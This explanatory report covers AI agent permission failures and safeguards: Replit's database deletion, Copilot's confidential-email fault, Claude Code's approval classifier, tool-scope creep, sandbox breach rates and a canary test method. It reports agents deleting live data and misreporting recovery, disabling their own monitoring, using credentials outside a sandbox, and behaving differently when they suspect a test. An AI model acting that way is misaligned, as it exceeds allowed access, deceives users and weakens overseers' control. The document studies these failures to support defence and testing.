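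Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery tools, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch live code. Separating the databases is the most convincing fix because it can protect live data even from an agent that ignores every instruction. Replit now says in its documentation that the two databases run on different companies' infrastructure. A customer could test the separation by creating a throwaway app, putting a dummy record in its live database, and asking the agent to delete the record during development.

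### Confidential emails in Copilot

In early 2026, a limit failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can search a worker's email and documents. Companies can label items as confidential and set a policy to keep Copilot from processing them. Microsoft promises that Copilot won't read or use the content of these items, though it may still list them as sources.

Copilot summarised some of these emails anyway. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Customers reported the fault on 21 January, Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. TechInformed notes that the public incident records do not include the fault's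 start date or the number of organisations and emails affected.

Microsoft said Copilot had returned only emails that users had written themselves, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already allowed to see. If so, the labelling policy failed but the account's access rights still worked, which would make the incident much less serious than a leak between colleagues. A user could still have pasted a confidential summary into a shared document without realising where it came from.

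In the same statement, which appears in Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*, Microsoft said its "data protection policies remained intact". That is hard to reconcile with its advisory, which Windows Central quotes as saying that Copilot was "incorrectly" processing confidential emails even though customers had set a policy against it. Copilot didn't follow that policy, even if it remained in place.

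A writer at Office365ITPros tested Copilot after the repair by sending a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content, which is what Microsoft promises. This is a good test, but one email can't show that the fix works everywhere. Checking only the inbox in January would have revealed nothing wrong, so a tester should put a different labelled message in every folder.

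Access rights can also be enforced correctly and still be too broad. John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that security experts worry about how much that includes. An employee might never come across a carelessly shared layoff plan, but an assistant that searches every file available to them can find it in seconds.

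### Letting a classifier approve actions

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the default mode for interactive sessions now leaves the approval of actions to a classifier instead of asking the user. Kochar and colleagues think this mode should be more restrictive. Anthropic argues that the classifier is safer than most users.

The argument rests on approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were safe. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command partway through their coding tasks. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of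 the same commands (89%).

Testers also became less careful as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. Human approval therefore added almost nothing to the classifier in this experiment. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943 of the dangerous ones, or 89.6%, and missed the other 110.

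The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers. The experiment therefore probably understates how well an engineer would review commands before changing a live payment system. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that teams using the mode complete about 25% more code changes. But even if real users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

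Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

### What the classifier misses

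Anthropic's earlier engineering article is more cautious. It reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The 52 overreaching actions were probably harder to judge than the clearly dangerous commands in the later experiment.

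A 17% miss rate is the share of attempted actions outside the agent's permissions that the classifier fails to catch, not the share of sessions that end badly. If an agent attempted one such action in every 1,000 sessions, the classifier would let one through about every 5,900 sessions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. Agents can make the same mistake. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

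To keep the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool results before the classifier reviews the session. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. With less information, it may be unable to tell some things apart. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", for example, the classifier may not be able to tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

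Outside tests support some of Anthropic's claims. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied invented attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier missed 7% of attacks across both sets, down from 12%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios with hidden hostile instructions ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. However, such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so most of the protection in that test came from the models themselves.

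A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions used to start with permission checks turned off. The classifier is a clear improvement for the many users who had already stopped checking, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Tools the user never approved

A permission can also fail because the product changes after the user grants it. Kochar and colleagues built a prototype productivity assistant whose user agrees to file access and web search. Six months later, an update adds a tool that sends email and another that tracks the user's behavior in the background. Without a safeguard, both become available as soon as the update arrives, even though the user never agreed to them.

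The researchers' solution is to save a dated record of the kinds of tools the user accepted and check every use of a tool against it. New kinds stay off until the user approves them. Because the record lists only kinds of tools, this check might still allow a more powerful version of an accepted tool, such as a file tool that can now delete as well as read. Recording what each tool can do would be safer, but users would have to answer more questions.

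A second problem arises when one agent passes work to another. In a different prototype, a user asks for help planning a trip to Japan and doesn't want the system to save anything. The main agent passes the request to a search agent, which passes its results to a third agent to write the itinerary. If the user's preference stays with the main agent, the others have no way to follow it. Kochar and colleagues therefore attached it to every message and tool call. The system then saved nothing about the trip, and the user got the same itinerary.

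The two main protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other have no field for privacy preferences, so the researchers used a general-purpose field, which an agent from another company might ignore. Even when a preference arrives, the recipient decides whether to honor it. When another of the researchers' prototypes researched a phone on eight publishers' websites, the publishers that respected the preference stopped logging the visits, but the AI provider's own log barely changed.

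Permissions to act can get lost in the same way. When Claude Code gives part of a job to a helper agent, the helper receives the main agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier before the handoff, when it can still compare the delegated task with the user's request. The classifier checks again when the helper finishes, in case hostile text misled the helper, but this second check only adds a warning.

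### Breach rates in a weakened sandbox

Some developers measure how often their models overstep a limit when they have the chance. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from a sandbox the company had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

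That is a large improvement, but neither figure is the chance of a breach in ordinary use, because a sound sandbox would have blocked the attempts and many everyday tasks give an agent no reason to look outside it. The rates are more useful for comparing models.

Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. If a model suspected a test in 80% of scenarios and never broke the limit in those, an overall rate of 3.1% would mean that it broke the limit in 15.5% of the scenarios it took to be real. A model could also break the limit more often when it suspects a test, because it believes that nothing in the test is real.

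Comparing runs in which the model says it suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't would help only a little. A model may suspect a test without saying so, and the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways, such as being more obviously tempting. Tests that resemble ordinary work should reduce the problem, and researchers could use records from real sessions to check whether the rates hold outside of tests.

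### A forbidden file and a forbidden recipient

A user or company can test an agent's permissions without access to the model. The test needs a spare computer or account with invented files and contacts, so that a failure harms nobody.

1. Put a canary, such as the tortoise Pellworth Oriel, in a file that the permission forbids the agent to open. Put a different canary in a file it may use.
2. Add a forbidden recipient to the contacts, using a mailbox that the tester owns.
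3. Set the permission and save its exact wording. Note whether an instruction, a classifier or something firmer enforces it.
4. Give the agent varied tasks. In some, the forbidden file and recipient should be irrelevant. In others they should be useful, for example because the permitted file lacks a figure that the agent needs for a report.
5. Record what happens outside the agent, using the operating system's log of opened files, the test mailbox and a recording of network traffic. The agent must not be able to change these records.

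The agent's own report is not evidence that it stayed within its permissions, as Lemkin's experience with Replit suggests. A tester should still save the report, because one that omits a logged action is itself a finding. *FORGETMENOT* similarly used an outside record, the emails in which Gemini disclosed stored memories.

For each task, the tester notes whether the agent left the forbidden items alone, asked for permission, tried and failed to use them, or used them. A failed attempt means the restriction worked, but also that the user's safety depended on whatever blocked the agent. If the only barrier was a classifier, a later attempt might get through.

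The tester should open the forbidden file by hand to confirm that the log records the access, then repeat the tasks with the restrictions lifted. If the agent never uses the file or writes to the recipient even when allowed to, its compliance under the restrictions is weak evidence that it obeys them. The tester should also count how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

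A tester has to know what enforces a limit to test the right mechanism. In Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it, the classifier doesn't review file reads or edits inside the project folder, because it concentrates on actions that could do more damage. A ban on reading a file therefore has to come from a separate permission rule, the operating system or the account's access rights.

Some tasks should involve a helper agent, and some should come late in a long session, when an early instruction may have less influence. By the earlier calculation, a tester would need 96 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 3.1% of runs, but only seven for one that occurs in 39%. Updates can add tools, so it is worth comparing the tool list and repeating a few tasks after each update.

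### Safer permissions and what they cost

Narrow access is the most dependable protection, because it limits the damage even if the model, the classifier and the user all make mistakes. An agent that prepares invoices needs the invoice folder, not the whole drive, and one that reports on sales can use a read-only database login. However, the agent will sometimes lack access it legitimately needs. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and some tasks need a network connection that breaks the isolation.

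Permissions should also expire. In Kochar and colleagues' productivity prototype, the user's original consent was six months old when the new tools arrived. If access had ended with the task, or after a month, the user would have had a reason to review the list. But an expired permission can stop a scheduled job without anyone noticing, so the product should warn the user before access ends.

Asking for confirmation works best when it is rare. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. They may reject many plans for reasons other than safety, but the difference suggests that they read plans more carefully. It seems sensible to save confirmation for plans and for actions that the user can't undo.

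In Kochar and colleagues' travel-booking prototype, four of the agent's six actions ran without the user's approval under the platform's default settings. With the researchers' safeguard on, the agent had to ask before any action that the user hadn't already allowed, such as buying a non-refundable ticket or sending passport details to the airline. If the user didn't answer, it did not act, so a traveller who was asleep might lose a cheap fare.

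An agent may not need to ask permission as often if its actions can be undone. It can save an email as a draft, move a file to a recycling folder, or work on a copy of a database. Lemkin got his data back even though the agent had told him it couldn't be recovered. A user who plans to rely on a backup should try restoring it before giving an agent permission to delete the original.

Finally, users need a way to revoke an agent's access. Kochar and colleagues found a documented way to do this and clear the agent's working data in only 11 of 28 products. A tester can check whether revocation works by scheduling a harmless task, revoking access before the task is due, and seeing whether it still runs. Where possible, users should revoke access at the email or storage service, so that the service rejects the agent's requests even if the agent's maker has failed to remove its key. They will have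 to reconnect the agent to use it again, and revoking access does not delete files the agent has already copied or sent.
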